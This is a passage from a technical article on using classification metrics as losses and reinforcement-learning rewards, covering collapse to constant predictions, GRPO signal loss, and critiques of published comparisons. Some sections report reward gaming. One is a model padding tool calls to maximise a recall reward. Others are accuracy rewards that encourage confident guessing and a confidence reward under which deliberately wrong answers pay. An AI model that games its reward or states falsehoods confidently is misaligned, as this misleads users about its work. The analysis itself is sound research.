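4. Compare the average batch metric with the metric on the whole training set. A model that flags nobody in the screening example has an average F1 of 0.524 in batches of 32 but 0 on the whole set. A gap like this points to batches without positives. Another sign is a loss that keeps improving while the positive predictions disappear, as in the fetal heart images. Check how the program handles 0/0 and how large ε is, then use larger batches or put positives in each one.

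5. Measure the gradient with respect to z, separately for positive and negative cases, and compare it with the gradient of cross-entropy at the same scores. If the loss is flat and the positives have almost no gradient, try a shallower smooth step, Adam, a mixed loss or a warm start. If the gradient is large but the scores keep sinking, the loss is pushing them down, and a warm start will probably end the same way.

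6. Train on a small subset that the model can separate perfectly, such as 20 clearly positive and 20 clearly negative cases. A constant classifier can't be optimal for accuracy or F1 on such data. If training still collapses, look for swapped labels, a step that is too steep or an error in the loss. If it succeeds, repeat the test with 20 positives and 980 negatives, using the original batch size. A collapse that appears only in the second test comes from the imbalance or the batches, and the developer can try each repair on these 1,000 cases before paying for another full run.

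## Using the metric as a reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that earned high rewards. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so a developer can use accuracy or F1 exactly as defined, without a smooth approximation. But the same predictions still maximize the metric, and rewarding accuracy also brings back the flat gradients seen with soft accuracy.

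### The average reward is soft accuracy

The model now answers "positive" with probability equal to its score s, and earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is s on a positive case and 1 − s on a negative one, and the average of these over the dataset is soft accuracy. *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025) makes the same point about language models, whose expected reward under this scheme is the probability of a correct answer.

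On the screening data, the best policy (the model's rule for choosing answers) therefore still flags nobody.

The average gradient is also the same as for soft accuracy. The simplest method, REINFORCE, samples an answer, multiplies the gradient of its log-probability by its reward, and moves the weights in the resulting direction. On a positive case, the model answers "positive" with probability s, and the slope of log s with respect to the unbounded output z is 1 − s. The answer "negative" gets zero reward, so it doesn't change the weights. The average slope is therefore s(1 − s). Under cross-entropy, the slope is 1 − s every time, because the label supplies the right answer and the model doesn't have to sample it by chance.

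Sampling also adds noise. Li and Ng show that the variance of the estimate is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer. When p is small, the variance shrinks as p falls, but it grows relative to the average gradient. At p = 0.02, the standard deviation is seven times the average. Li and Ng call the variance extremely high when p is small, which is true only in this relative sense. A developer of a yes-or-no classifier has no reason to accept this noise, because the calculation can include both possible answers exactly. Sampling is useful when a model writes out its reasoning first, because there are far too many possible texts to add up.

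*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the difference from cross-entropy as a series:

log p = −(1 − p) − (1 − p)²/2 − (1 − p)³/3 − …

Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises only the first term, and the later terms matter most when right answers are rare. Drawing N answers and averaging the gradient over only the right ones recovers some of the later terms. According to *ANCORA* (2026), a paper on training models to reason, this gives the gradient of log p, multiplied by the probability that at least one answer is right. With eight answers and p = 0.02, that probability is 0.149, so the gradient is about 7.5 times as large as under REINFORCE.

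### When every answer in a group is the same

Language model developers often use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each answer gets a reward. An answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

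If all the answers in a group are the same, they all earn the same reward and every advantage is zero. A model that answers "positive" with probability 0.02 gives eight negative answers in a row with probability 0.98⁸, or 85%. It then learns nothing from the case, even if the patient is positive and all eight answers are wrong.

The table shows the average slope with respect to z on a positive case, for groups of eight, before GRPO limits the size of each update.

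| Probability of answering "positive" | Groups with no signal | REINFORCE | GRPO | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 85% | 0.0196 | 0.050 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 99.2% | 0.001 | 0.0026 | 0.999 |

GRPO updates the model more strongly than REINFORCE because it magnifies rare successes. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) calculates that in a group of 16 answers, a single right answer has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. The paper warns that GRPO magnifies a right answer just as much when it was reached without sound reasoning. Such lucky guesses are common on yes-or-no questions.

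But GRPO doesn't change which predictions are best. Its slope on a negative case has the same size as on a positive case but the opposite sign. The average slope for cases with conditional probability η is therefore the value in the table times 2η − 1, which is negative whenever η is below 1/2. GRPO moves the screening model towards predicting negative for every case faster than REINFORCE does.

In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems when they trained a language model to classify documents. On one task, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, only 21.9% of the groups of eight answers contained both right and wrong ones at the start of training. The answers were all right in 69.5% of groups and all wrong in 8.6%. So they drew extra cases from each class,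 discarded the groups that were all right or all wrong, and filled every batch with equal numbers from each class. Training reached its peak three to five times as fast as with balanced batches alone.

Balancing mattered most for predicting which hospital patients would be readmitted, where 22% of cases were positive. Without it, the model predicted readmission for only 6% of patients, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.620 before reinforcement learning to 0.586. With balancing, macro-F1 rose to 0.652. Zhou and colleagues call the unbalanced result a collapse, but the model may partly have been maximizing its reward. If few patients have a readmission probability above 1/2, the most accurate model predicts few readmissions. Balancing the classes changes the target from accuracy to balanced accuracy.

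Many developers also penalise the model for moving too far from its starting point, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives the formula for the best policy under this penalty. For a yes-or-no answer, the best policy adds (2η − 1)/β to the starting log-odds of "positive", where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the screening model starts at 0.5 for everyone and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives scores of 0.12 for group A, 0.17 for B and 0.38 for C. The model still flags nobody at a threshold of 0.5, but its scores rank the groups correctly, so a lower threshold can flag group C. If β is 0.05 instead, all three scores are below 0.01.

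Dymetman studies a different kind of collapse, in which a model keeps giving the same right answer when there are many. This doesn't arise with yes-or-no questions, which have only one right answer.

### A temporary collapse that outlasts training

Imbalance can also produce a constant policy when a perfect one exists. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) derive this in an appendix to *Connect the Dots*, a paper on training AI agents. Their model receives either (0.6, 0.4), with probability ρ, or (0.4, 0.6), and chooses one of two actions. The reward is the number in the chosen position, so action 1 is right for the first pair and action 2 for the second. The expected reward is 0.4 plus 0.2 times soft accuracy.

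The policy has a weight for each number and a bias for each action, and all four start at zero. The derivation assumes exact average gradients and infinitely small steps.

With ρ = 1/2, the biases stay at zero and the policy learns to choose the right action for both pairs. With ρ = 0.8, the biases move towards action 1. Because the two pairs look so similar, most of what the policy learns from the common one carries over to the rare one. The log-odds of the right action for the rare pair initially fall at a rate of 0.074, of which the biases account for 0.06. The policy soon chooses action 1 every time.

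Chen and colleagues prove that this collapse is temporary. The common pair's gradient fades once the policy handles it well, and eventually the policy learns the right action for both pairs. But this can take a very long time. In their simulation with ρ = 0.8, the policy still preferred action 1 for both pairs after 800,000 updates of 128 samples each. Their equations imply that the probability of the right action for the rare pair was about 0.03% by then, and that it would start to recover only after more than 10¹⁴ updates.

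A small penalty on large weights makes the collapse permanent. With this penalty, policies trained with ρ at 0.7 or above strongly favoured action 1 for both pairs. At least at ρ = 0.8, this is a failure of training rather than a degenerate optimum, because always choosing action 1 scores about 0.559 after the penalty, while the policy trained on balanced data would score 0.569. Chen and colleagues recommend balancing the training tasks to prevent the collapse. Their model is far simpler than a language model, so the derivation shows how the collapse can happen but doesn't predict how long it would last in a large network.

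*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, when there is a single situation and each action has its own parameter, following exact gradients leads to the best action, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of updates. Sharing parameters can break this guarantee. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) constructs problems in learning from logged data where the number of local maxima grows exponentially with the number of actions. Sampling makes learning harder still, because a policy that is certain of a wrong answer never draws the right one. Li and Ng call such policies spurious local optima, although they acknowledge that, strictly, each lies on a flat plateau at the lowest possible reward.

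### BinaryPPO's reported gains

*BinaryPPO* (Pandey and Jin, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning beats supervised training by 40 to 60 percentage points on yes-or-no tasks, with accuracies of up to 99%. A gain this large needs an explanation if the expected reward is only soft accuracy, and the paper gives several reasons for caution.

- The supervised baselines barely learned anything. On film reviews, a task that Zhou and colleagues list among the simpler ones, they got 51% to 55% right.
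- Without a term that rewards varied answers, accuracy on the same reviews fell to 7.7% for one model and 4.8% for the other. A constant classifier gets about half of them right, and reversing every answer would give over 92%. Reversed labels or a scoring error are therefore more likely than a collapse.
- The training objective includes a cross-entropy term, so the comparison doesn't isolate the reward. As printed, with the program minimising the objective, this term would make correct labels less likely.
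- One model scored 95% to 97% on a causal reasoning dataset but exactly 50% on a separate validation set. The high scores may therefore reflect memorised training cases.

The results don't show that a reward finds better classifiers than cross-entropy does.

### F1 as a reward for a set of answers

F1 makes a poor reward for a single yes-or-no answer. A true positive earns 1 and either kind of error earns 0, but a true negative gives 0/0. If 0/0 counts as 1, the reward is accuracy, and flagging nobody gets the highest reward on the screening data. If it counts as 0, only true positives earn anything, so flagging everyone gets the highest reward.

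F1 works better as a reward when each answer is a set, such as the topics of an article, because each sampled set then has its own F1. Training maximises the expected F1 of these sets, which can differ from soft F1, as it did in the earlier batch of four cases. Averaging over questions gives the mean of their F1 scores instead of the F1 from pooled counts, as with the two clinics.

*One Policy Is Enough* (Dariani, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used such rewards to train language models to answer chemistry questions with software tools. Each question had a reference list of tool calls, with an average of 3.15 calls per list. The paper compared a reward for recall, the share of reference calls that the model made, with several versions of F1. The table shows one model's scores, in percent, for calling the right tools.

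| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | Calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 86.2 | 85.6 | not reported |
| Recall reward | 19.7 | 98.3 | 32.8 | 18.33 |
| F1 reward | 94.3 | 90.0 | 92.1 | 3.06 |

The recall reward doesn't penalize unnecessary calls, so the model made as many as it could, just as a classifier can maximize recall by labeling every patient positive. Half of the calls repeated a tool the model had already used, and in 97% of cases it exhausted its budget without answering the question. Training raised recall but left the model far less useful than it was before training.

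Adding precision to the reward fixed the problem. With all three F1 rewards in the comparison, the number of calls stayed within 0.1 of the reference and every run ended with an answer. The F1 reward in the table treats the calls as a list, so each repeated call lowers precision, which would not happen if it treated them as a set.

A high F1 for tool calls doesn't guarantee a good answer, because this reward doesn't depend on the final answer. Dariani and colleagues trained another model, Llama-3.1-8B, on worked examples and then on the F1 reward. The second stage raised its tool F1 from 94.8% to 95.9%, but the share of correct final answers fell from 69.5% to 64.0%.

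### Why accuracy rewards guessing

A language model can usually decline to answer. Accuracy gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If the model's best guess is right with probability p, guessing scores p on average, so it beats abstaining whenever p is above zero. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this to explain why models still state falsehoods confidently after training meant to prevent it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

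They propose stating a confidence target t in each question and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If an answer has probability p of being correct, its expected score is then p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is positive exactly when p > t. For t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. For t = 0.75, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3. The penalty sets a probability threshold, as error weights do for a classifier.

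Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published a later version of the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). It establishes what accuracy rewards, but not how many false statements come from guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model can also repeat a common human misconception, and may then be both wrong and confident. A penalty for wrong answers wouldn't stop a model from giving an answer it rates as 95% likely.

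Li and Ng found that reasoning models gave more false answers than comparable ordinary models on three benchmarks. Some of the reasoning models were trained only on another model's written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Li and Ng also examined 200 errors by one reasoning model and found that most came from mistakes in its reasoning.

Rewarding abstention changes the incentive to guess. If "I don't know" earns r and a wrong answer earns 0, answering is better only when p, the probability of being correct, is above r. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers with little loss of accuracy, especially for larger models.

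Too high a reward for abstaining creates the opposite degenerate optimum. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) rewards "I don't know" as much as a right answer, so a model that never answers gets the maximum reward. But the trained model abstained on only 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual knowledge, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. The reward can't explain why the model still answered those questions, because answering never earns more than abstaining.

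### Rewarding honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) have the model state a confidence q along with its answer. The reward is c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the squared term is the Brier score. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true confidence.

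Both parts of the reward are necessary. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) tests a reward based on the Brier score alone, under which a wrong answer given with zero confidence receives the same reward as a correct answer given with full confidence.

Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic loss also fails, although both are proper. The highest expected reward for an answer with probability p of being right is p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p). At p = 0.3 this is −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. The model therefore earns more by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues show that a bounded loss avoids this problem if the reward for correctness is large enough.

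They trained a language model on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The table compares this reward with plain accuracy and with a second model trained afterwards to predict whether each answer is right.

| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
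| Accuracy reward, second model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Accuracy and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The combined reward reduced accuracy by less than one point. But fitting the confidence afterwards, without changing the reward, gave most of the same improvement in calibration, although it requires training and running a second large model.

On the screening data, the best policy under the combined reward still answers "negative" for every patient, because that is always the more likely answer. But its stated confidence is 0.995 for group A, 0.90 for B and 0.625 for C, so a developer can get the best possible F1, 0.375, by flagging every patient for whom the stated confidence is below 0.8125.

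## How metric losses, cross-entropy and ranking losses compare

Ranking losses train a model only to put examples in the right order, so a model can rank the screening patients correctly and still flag none of them. In published comparisons, smooth metric losses usually score higher than cross-entropy, and ranking losses score far lower than both. Much of this difference comes from the thresholds the researchers used.

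### Ranking losses

Most ranking losses are based on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the share of negative cases that the classifier flags, with one point per threshold. The area equals the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting as half.

The screening example has 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 pairs of a positive and a negative case. If the model scores each group at its η:

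- each of the 75 positives in group C beats 9,675 negatives and ties with 125;
- each of the 80 positives in group B beats 8,955 negatives and ties with 720;
- each of the 45 positives in group A ties with 8,955 negatives.

The total is 1,677,000, so the AUROC is 0.856, although the model flags nobody at a threshold of 0.5.

The number of correctly ordered pairs changes only when two cases swap places, so its slope is zero almost everywhere, like that of accuracy. Developers therefore use a smooth pairwise loss such as log(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the positive case's output z minus the negative case's. For each pair, this loss pushes the positive case's output up and the negative case's output down with equal strength. That strength is 0.88 for a badly ordered pair with d = −2 and 0.12 for a well ordered one with d = 2.

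These pushes cancel in the model's bias, so the bias never moves. This prevents the collapse in which the bias sinks before the model learns to use the features. In the blood-test example, b stays at 0 while w rises, so the AUROC is perfect after the first step. But the negative patients keep a score of exactly 0.5, so the default threshold flags every patient.

Adding the same constant to every output does not change d for any pair. This pairwise loss is lowest when z equals the log-odds of η plus any constant, so every model in this table has the lowest possible loss and an AUROC of 0.856.

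| Constant added to z | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Flagged at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 0.375 | Nobody |
| 1 | 0.013 | 0.23 | 0.62 | C |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.92 | B and C |
| 6 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.996 | Everyone |

A developer who trains on a ranking loss therefore has to choose a threshold afterwards. With this particular loss, the developer can turn the scores into probabilities by adding the constant that makes the mean score equal the prevalence.

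Average precision depends more on the top of the ranking than AUROC does. It is the average, over the positive cases, of the precision among all cases ranked at least as high as each one. Suppose two of ten cases are positive. If they rank first and last, the AUROC is 0.5 and the average precision is (1 + 2/10)/2 = 0.60. If they rank fifth and sixth, the AUROC is still 0.5 but the average precision is only 0.27. A smooth version of average precision replaces each comparison of two cases with a sigmoid of the difference in their outputs, so adding the same constant to every output doesn't change it either.

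Ranking cases by η maximises both AUROC and average precision, so an ideal cross-entropy model already has the best ranking. The choice of loss matters for more restricted models, such as the earlier one that can use only one of two tests. Test 1 has the higher AUROC (0.78 against 0.64), but test 2 has the higher average precision (0.30 against 0.20). Maximising AUROC selects test 1, as cross-entropy does, while maximising average precision selects test 2, which has the better F1.

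A partial AUROC counts only part of the curve. *Towards a Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Critical Applications* (2025) describes losses that restrict the share of negatives flagged, and others that also restrict recall. If at most 1% of negatives may be flagged, test 2 also does better on partial AUROC. The paper is about the other end of the curve, where the classifier must not miss any positives.

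Another approach adjusts the loss during training. *Addressing the Loss-Metric Mismatch with Adaptive Loss Alignment* (2019) uses reinforcement learning to train a controller that sets the loss's parameters. The paper tests this method on classification error and the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates.

### Scores at different class balances

Tsoi and colleagues compared all three kinds of loss on four datasets. The tasks were to predict whether two people at a party were in the same conversation (30.3% positive), whether a person earned more than $50,000 (23.9%), whether a mammogram showed microcalcifications (2.3%) and whether a card payment was fraudulent (0.17%). They trained the same small network ten times on each loss and averaged F1 over thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. The last row, added here for comparison, shows the F1 from labelling every example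 positive.

| Training loss | 30.3% | 23.9% | 2.3% | 0.17% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft F1 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Soft accuracy | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial F1 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Soft AUROC | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Pairwise AUROC | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| None (flag everyone) | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

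Adversarial F1, an earlier method, took a median of 70 minutes to train, compared with 2.3 minutes for soft F1. Soft AUROC computes the ROC curve from soft counts at a series of thresholds. The pairwise loss, from a 2003 paper by Yan and colleagues, penalises each pair of a positive and a negative case unless the positive case's score is higher by a set margin.

Soft F1 has the highest F1 at every balance, but cross-entropy is about as accurate. Its accuracy on the four datasets is 0.85, 0.80, 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.85, 0.78, 0.98 and 1.00 for soft F1. On the income data, cross-entropy has a lower F1 than flagging everyone, which suggests a problem with the baseline.

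Han and colleagues compared AnyLoss, their steep, smooth version of F1, with cross-entropy on 102 datasets. The table shows the mean gain in F1 for a network with no hidden layer and for one with a hidden layer of two units.

| Positives | Datasets | Gain, no hidden layer | Gain, hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% to 40% | 31 | +0.057 | +0.040 |
| 20% to 30% | 19 | +0.142 | +0.096 |
| 10% to 20% | 37 | +0.122 | +0.137 |
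| Less than 10% | 15 | +0.167 | +0.222 |

The gain is generally larger when positives are rarer. The version of AnyLoss that targets accuracy beat both baselines on 69 datasets when the model had no hidden layer and on 66 when it had one, but the differences were too small to matter in practice, according to a statistical test. Cross-entropy with a threshold of 0.5 already targets the most accurate predictions, so there is less to gain from training on accuracy directly.

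### How the thresholds affect the comparison

Developers who train on cross-entropy to get a high F1 should tune the threshold, but the main comparisons of smooth losses omit this step. Han and colleagues report no tuning, and Lee and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5. The multiclass method EAST and its baselines predict the class with the highest score, which is the same as using a threshold of 0.5 when there are two classes. Mao and colleagues tuned the baseline's threshold, but their method, METRO, minimises weighted errors instead of a smooth F1.

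*Aligning Multiclass Neural Network Classifier Criterion with Task Performance Metrics*, the paper on EAST, presents the lack of a separate tuning step as an advantage. It also reports that EAST did better overall than a cross-entropy model chosen to match EAST's precision. That is a fairer test than using a threshold of 0.5, but matching precision is different from maximising F1.

Averaging over thresholds, as Tsoi and colleagues do, also favours soft F1. In the screening example, a calibrated model has an F1 of 0.258 at a threshold of 0.1, 0.375 at 0.2 and 0.3, and 0 at the other six thresholds, for an average of 0.11. A model trained on soft F1 gives group C a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0, so its F1 is 0.375 at all nine thresholds. Its average is more than three times as high, although both models reach the same F1 at their best threshold.

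The image experiments by Tsoi and colleagues fit this explanation. The experiments used CIFAR-10 for two yes-or-no tasks, recognising vehicles (40% positive) and recognising frogs (10% positive).

| Training loss | F1, vehicles | F1, frogs |
|---|---|---|
| Soft F1 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Soft accuracy | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.59 |

Soft F1 doesn't beat soft accuracy, which suggests that targeting the right metric isn't why it did better. Both losses push scores towards 0 and 1, which raises the average over thresholds. The networks may also have learned more from these losses, since their accuracy was one or two points higher than with cross-entropy.

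A model's F1 at its best threshold is at least as high as its average F1 over thresholds, so the cross-entropy networks could have reached at least 0.70 on the conversation data and 0.56 on the mammograms. Tsoi and colleagues note that developers can combine soft F1 with threshold tuning, and don't present the two as competitors.

### AUROC figures that don't measure ranking

On the income data, Tsoi and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.58 for cross-entropy and 0.50 for the network trained on the pairwise AUROC loss. Both values are low, probably because the team computed AUROC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores.

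Yes-or-no predictions have only two scores, so many pairs of a positive and a negative example tie. If the classifier has recall R and specificity S, it orders a pair correctly with probability RS and ties with probability R(1 − S) + (1 − R)S. Counting ties as half gives an AUROC of (R + S)/2, which is balanced accuracy. The calibrated screening model has an AUROC of 0.856 when computed from its scores but only 0.50 when computed from its predictions at a threshold of 0.5.

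The paper and its supplement also give precision and recall for soft F1, apparently from separate runs. These imply balanced accuracies of 0.81, 0.79, 0.77 and 0.89 on the four datasets. The reported AUROCs are 0.82, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.90, each within 0.01 of the corresponding balanced accuracy.

If this is right, the cross-entropy baseline on the income data also had a fault. Its accuracy of 0.80 and balanced accuracy of 0.58 imply that the network flagged only about 4% of people, averaged over the nine thresholds. It would have flagged at least 15% if its mean score had matched the prevalence of 23.9%, because a person with score s passes at least 10s − 1 of the thresholds, and the average person would therefore have passed at least 1.39 of the nine.

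The scores were therefore much too low on average. Minimising cross-entropy should make the mean score match the prevalence, so there was probably an error in the training or the evaluation. If so, the F1 of 0.26 doesn't show how well cross-entropy can perform on this data.

The soft AUROC networks may also have been better than they look. With a sigmoid as the smooth step, they had an average accuracy of 0.33, F1 of 0.25 and "AUROC" of 0.64 on the fraud data. These numbers fit a model that flags every case at six thresholds but at the other three has an accuracy near 1, a balanced accuracy of 0.92 and an F1 of about 0.74, not far below the 0.81 of soft F1 with the same step. If so, the networks learned a good ranking, but most of their scores were too high for most of the thresholds.

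Tsoi and colleagues suggest that AUROC performed poorly because of its assumptions about scale and because its gradient estimates may be biased. The missing constant is a simpler explanation for soft AUROC. For the pairwise loss, the results show only that the networks classified nearly everyone the same way at every threshold. The networks may have ranked cases well with all scores below 0.1, or learned nothing. Computing AUROC from the scores would show which.

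### 30% to 40% positive

When positives are this common, smooth losses have at most a small advantage. On the conversation data, soft F1 scored 0.75 and cross-entropy 0.70, but cross-entropy also reached 0.75 when Tsoi and colleagues weighted the classes by inverse frequency or repeated positive cases until the classes were balanced. *Aligning Multiclass Neural Network Classifier Criterion with Task Performance Metrics* reports 0.734 for EAST and 0.730 for cross-entropy on the same dataset, a gap smaller than the variation between runs.

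AnyLoss has a mean gain of 0.04 to 0.06 in this range, but the standard deviation between datasets is about 0.09, so cross-entropy probably did better on some of them. On a large dataset of simulated Titanic passengers (38% positive), the gain was 0.005 without a hidden layer and 0.017 with one.

### 20% to 30% positive

The largest reported gap, 0.63 for soft F1 against 0.26 on the income data, is mostly due to the faulty baseline. Cross-entropy reached 0.56 with class weights and 0.59 with repeated positives, which reduces the gap to about 0.04. A linear support vector machine trained to minimise its error rate reached 0.60, while the same type of model trained for F1 reached 0.48.

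In the EAST experiments, cross-entropy did even worse on this data. Its F1 was 0.148, and its accuracy was 0.782, barely above the 0.761 from flagging nobody. EAST's F1 of 0.364 was higher than cross-entropy's but lower than the 0.39 from flagging everyone.

Smooth losses can also collapse to all-positive at this balance. Tsoi and colleagues trained networks on soft versions of F2 and F3, which give more weight to recall:

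| Training loss | Precision | Recall | F2 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft F1 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
| Soft F2 | 0.27 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Soft F3 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.76 |

Flagging everyone has a precision of 0.24, an F2 of 0.61 and an F3 of 0.76, so the networks trained on soft F3 had essentially collapsed to flagging everyone. This wasn't the best possible F3, because the networks trained on soft F2 got a higher one. Similarly, the networks trained on soft F1 got a higher F2 than those trained on soft F2. But on the mammograms, training on F2 and F3 worked as intended. Recall rose from 0.55 to 0.71 with F2 and 0.81 with F3, while precision fell from 0.70 to 0.57 and 0.44.

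### 5% to 20% positive

In this range, cross-entropy with a threshold of 0.5 often misses many positives, and AnyLoss has a clear advantage over it. But resampling removes most of that advantage. Han and colleagues compared the two on four datasets, using a network without a hidden layer.

| Data | Positives | Cross-entropy | With SMOTE | With fewer negatives | AnyLoss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
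| Artificial | 10% | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Breast cancer | 9% | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Diabetes | 8% | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Card fraud | 5% | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Resampled cross-entropy has a higher F1 than AnyLoss on three of the four datasets and a slightly lower one on diabetes. The comparison favours resampling a little, because Han and colleagues tried ten resampling rates and reported the one with the highest F1. AnyLoss doesn't require this search, which saves training time. A threshold search also avoids repeated training, but Han and colleagues didn't test one.

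Musayev isolates the effect of the threshold by computing F1 for the same fitted model, on the same test cases, at the default and tuned thresholds. Doing the same with Han and colleagues' cross-entropy networks would show how much of AnyLoss's gain tuning the threshold alone could achieve.

The gain was smaller with a larger network. When Han and colleagues trained ResNet50, a deep image network, to recognise one handwritten digit among ten, F1 was 0.965 with cross-entropy and 0.980 with AnyLoss. On the breast cancer data, a network with a hidden layer reached an F1 of 1.000 with AnyLoss, but the dataset has only 393 cases. About 36 are positive, so each of the ten test folds contains only three or four positives.

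Lee and colleagues' results with 10% positive examples are harder to interpret. They weighted every loss by inverse class frequency. Cross-entropy did not improve during 120 epochs of training to recognise T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, so they left it out of the comparison. They suggest it needed more time. But ResNet50 did well on a similar task with cross-entropy, so the problem may lie in the training setup.

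On the task of recognising airplanes in CIFAR-10, soft F1 had the highest test accuracy of all the losses, about 0.9. Lee and colleagues point out that 0.9 is also the base rate, the accuracy of a classifier that never predicts airplane. Their case-by-case loss had the best F1 on the validation data.

### Less than 5% positive

Soft F1 has its largest credible advantage here, but its results depend heavily on which approximation to the step function is used. On the mammograms, it averaged 0.63 with the three-line step, with a standard deviation of 0.04 between runs, and 0.50 with a sigmoid, with a standard deviation of 0.29. On artificial data with 4.8% positives and batches of 1,024, it reached 0.50 with the three-line step and 0.27 with the sigmoid, compared with 0.21 for cross-entropy. The classifier trained on soft accuracy never identified a positive in that data.

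When the batch size rose from 128 to 4,096 on the same artificial data, the F1 score of networks trained with cross-entropy fell from 0.22 to 0.09, while that of networks trained on soft F1 with the three-line step stayed near 0.5. Accuracy was about 0.95 throughout. Larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch, so the cross-entropy networks may have needed longer training.

Tsoi and colleagues also tested a loss based on Dice, which is another name for F1. It reached only 0.19 on the mammograms and 0.10 on the fraud data. To explain similar results on images, they suggest that Dice suits segmentation better than classification, but this doesn't explain why another smooth version of F1 did so much better. The Dice loss may have done poorly because it was computed separately for each case, as segmentation programs often do for each image, which would leave negative cases without a gradient.

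Class weights, which helped cross-entropy on the more balanced datasets, hurt soft F1. Adding inverse-frequency weights to soft F1 lowered the network's F1 score from 0.63 to 0.31 on the mammograms and from 0.83 to 0.13 on the fraud data. Like balanced sampling, the weights lead the network to flag too many cases.

On the fraud data, cross-entropy's mean F1 of 0.50 has a standard deviation of 0.33. This is consistent with three of ten runs finding no fraud at any threshold and the other seven averaging an F1 of about 0.71. Soft F1 had a standard deviation of 0.02, so part of its advantage may be that it fails less often. Its scores varied this little even though about 17% of random batches of 1,024 payments contain no fraud.

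On the same fraud data, however, cross-entropy had a slightly higher F1 than EAST. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of estimating F1 from batches with so few positives.

The mammogram result is also less certain than the spread between runs suggests. Tsoi and colleagues repeated the training with different starting weights, but apparently on a single split of the data. The test set contains only about 52 positive cases, so finding one more raises recall by about two percentage points. A different split could put cross-entropy (0.56) ahead of soft F1 (0.63).

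Tsoi and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could repeat the comparison, tuning each model's threshold on the validation data and computing AUROC and average precision from the scores. If the model trained on soft F1 no longer had a higher F1 than the one trained on cross-entropy, its advantage came from the threshold. If its F1 was still higher, and its average precision was too, it had learned a better ranking.

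## Which of these failures are cases of Goodhart's law

Only some of the failures in earlier sections are cases of Goodhart's law. The difference matters to a developer because better optimisation makes a Goodhart failure worse but repairs a failed training run. In its best-known form, the law is that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits this form to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The economist Charles Goodhart's original remark, from 1975, was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. A classifier that is 98% accurate but finds no positive cases looks like an obvious example, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang count both accuracy and overfitting among the law's instances in machine learning.

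### The four variants and a test

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation breaks the statistical link between a goal and the proxy used for it. They distinguish four variants:

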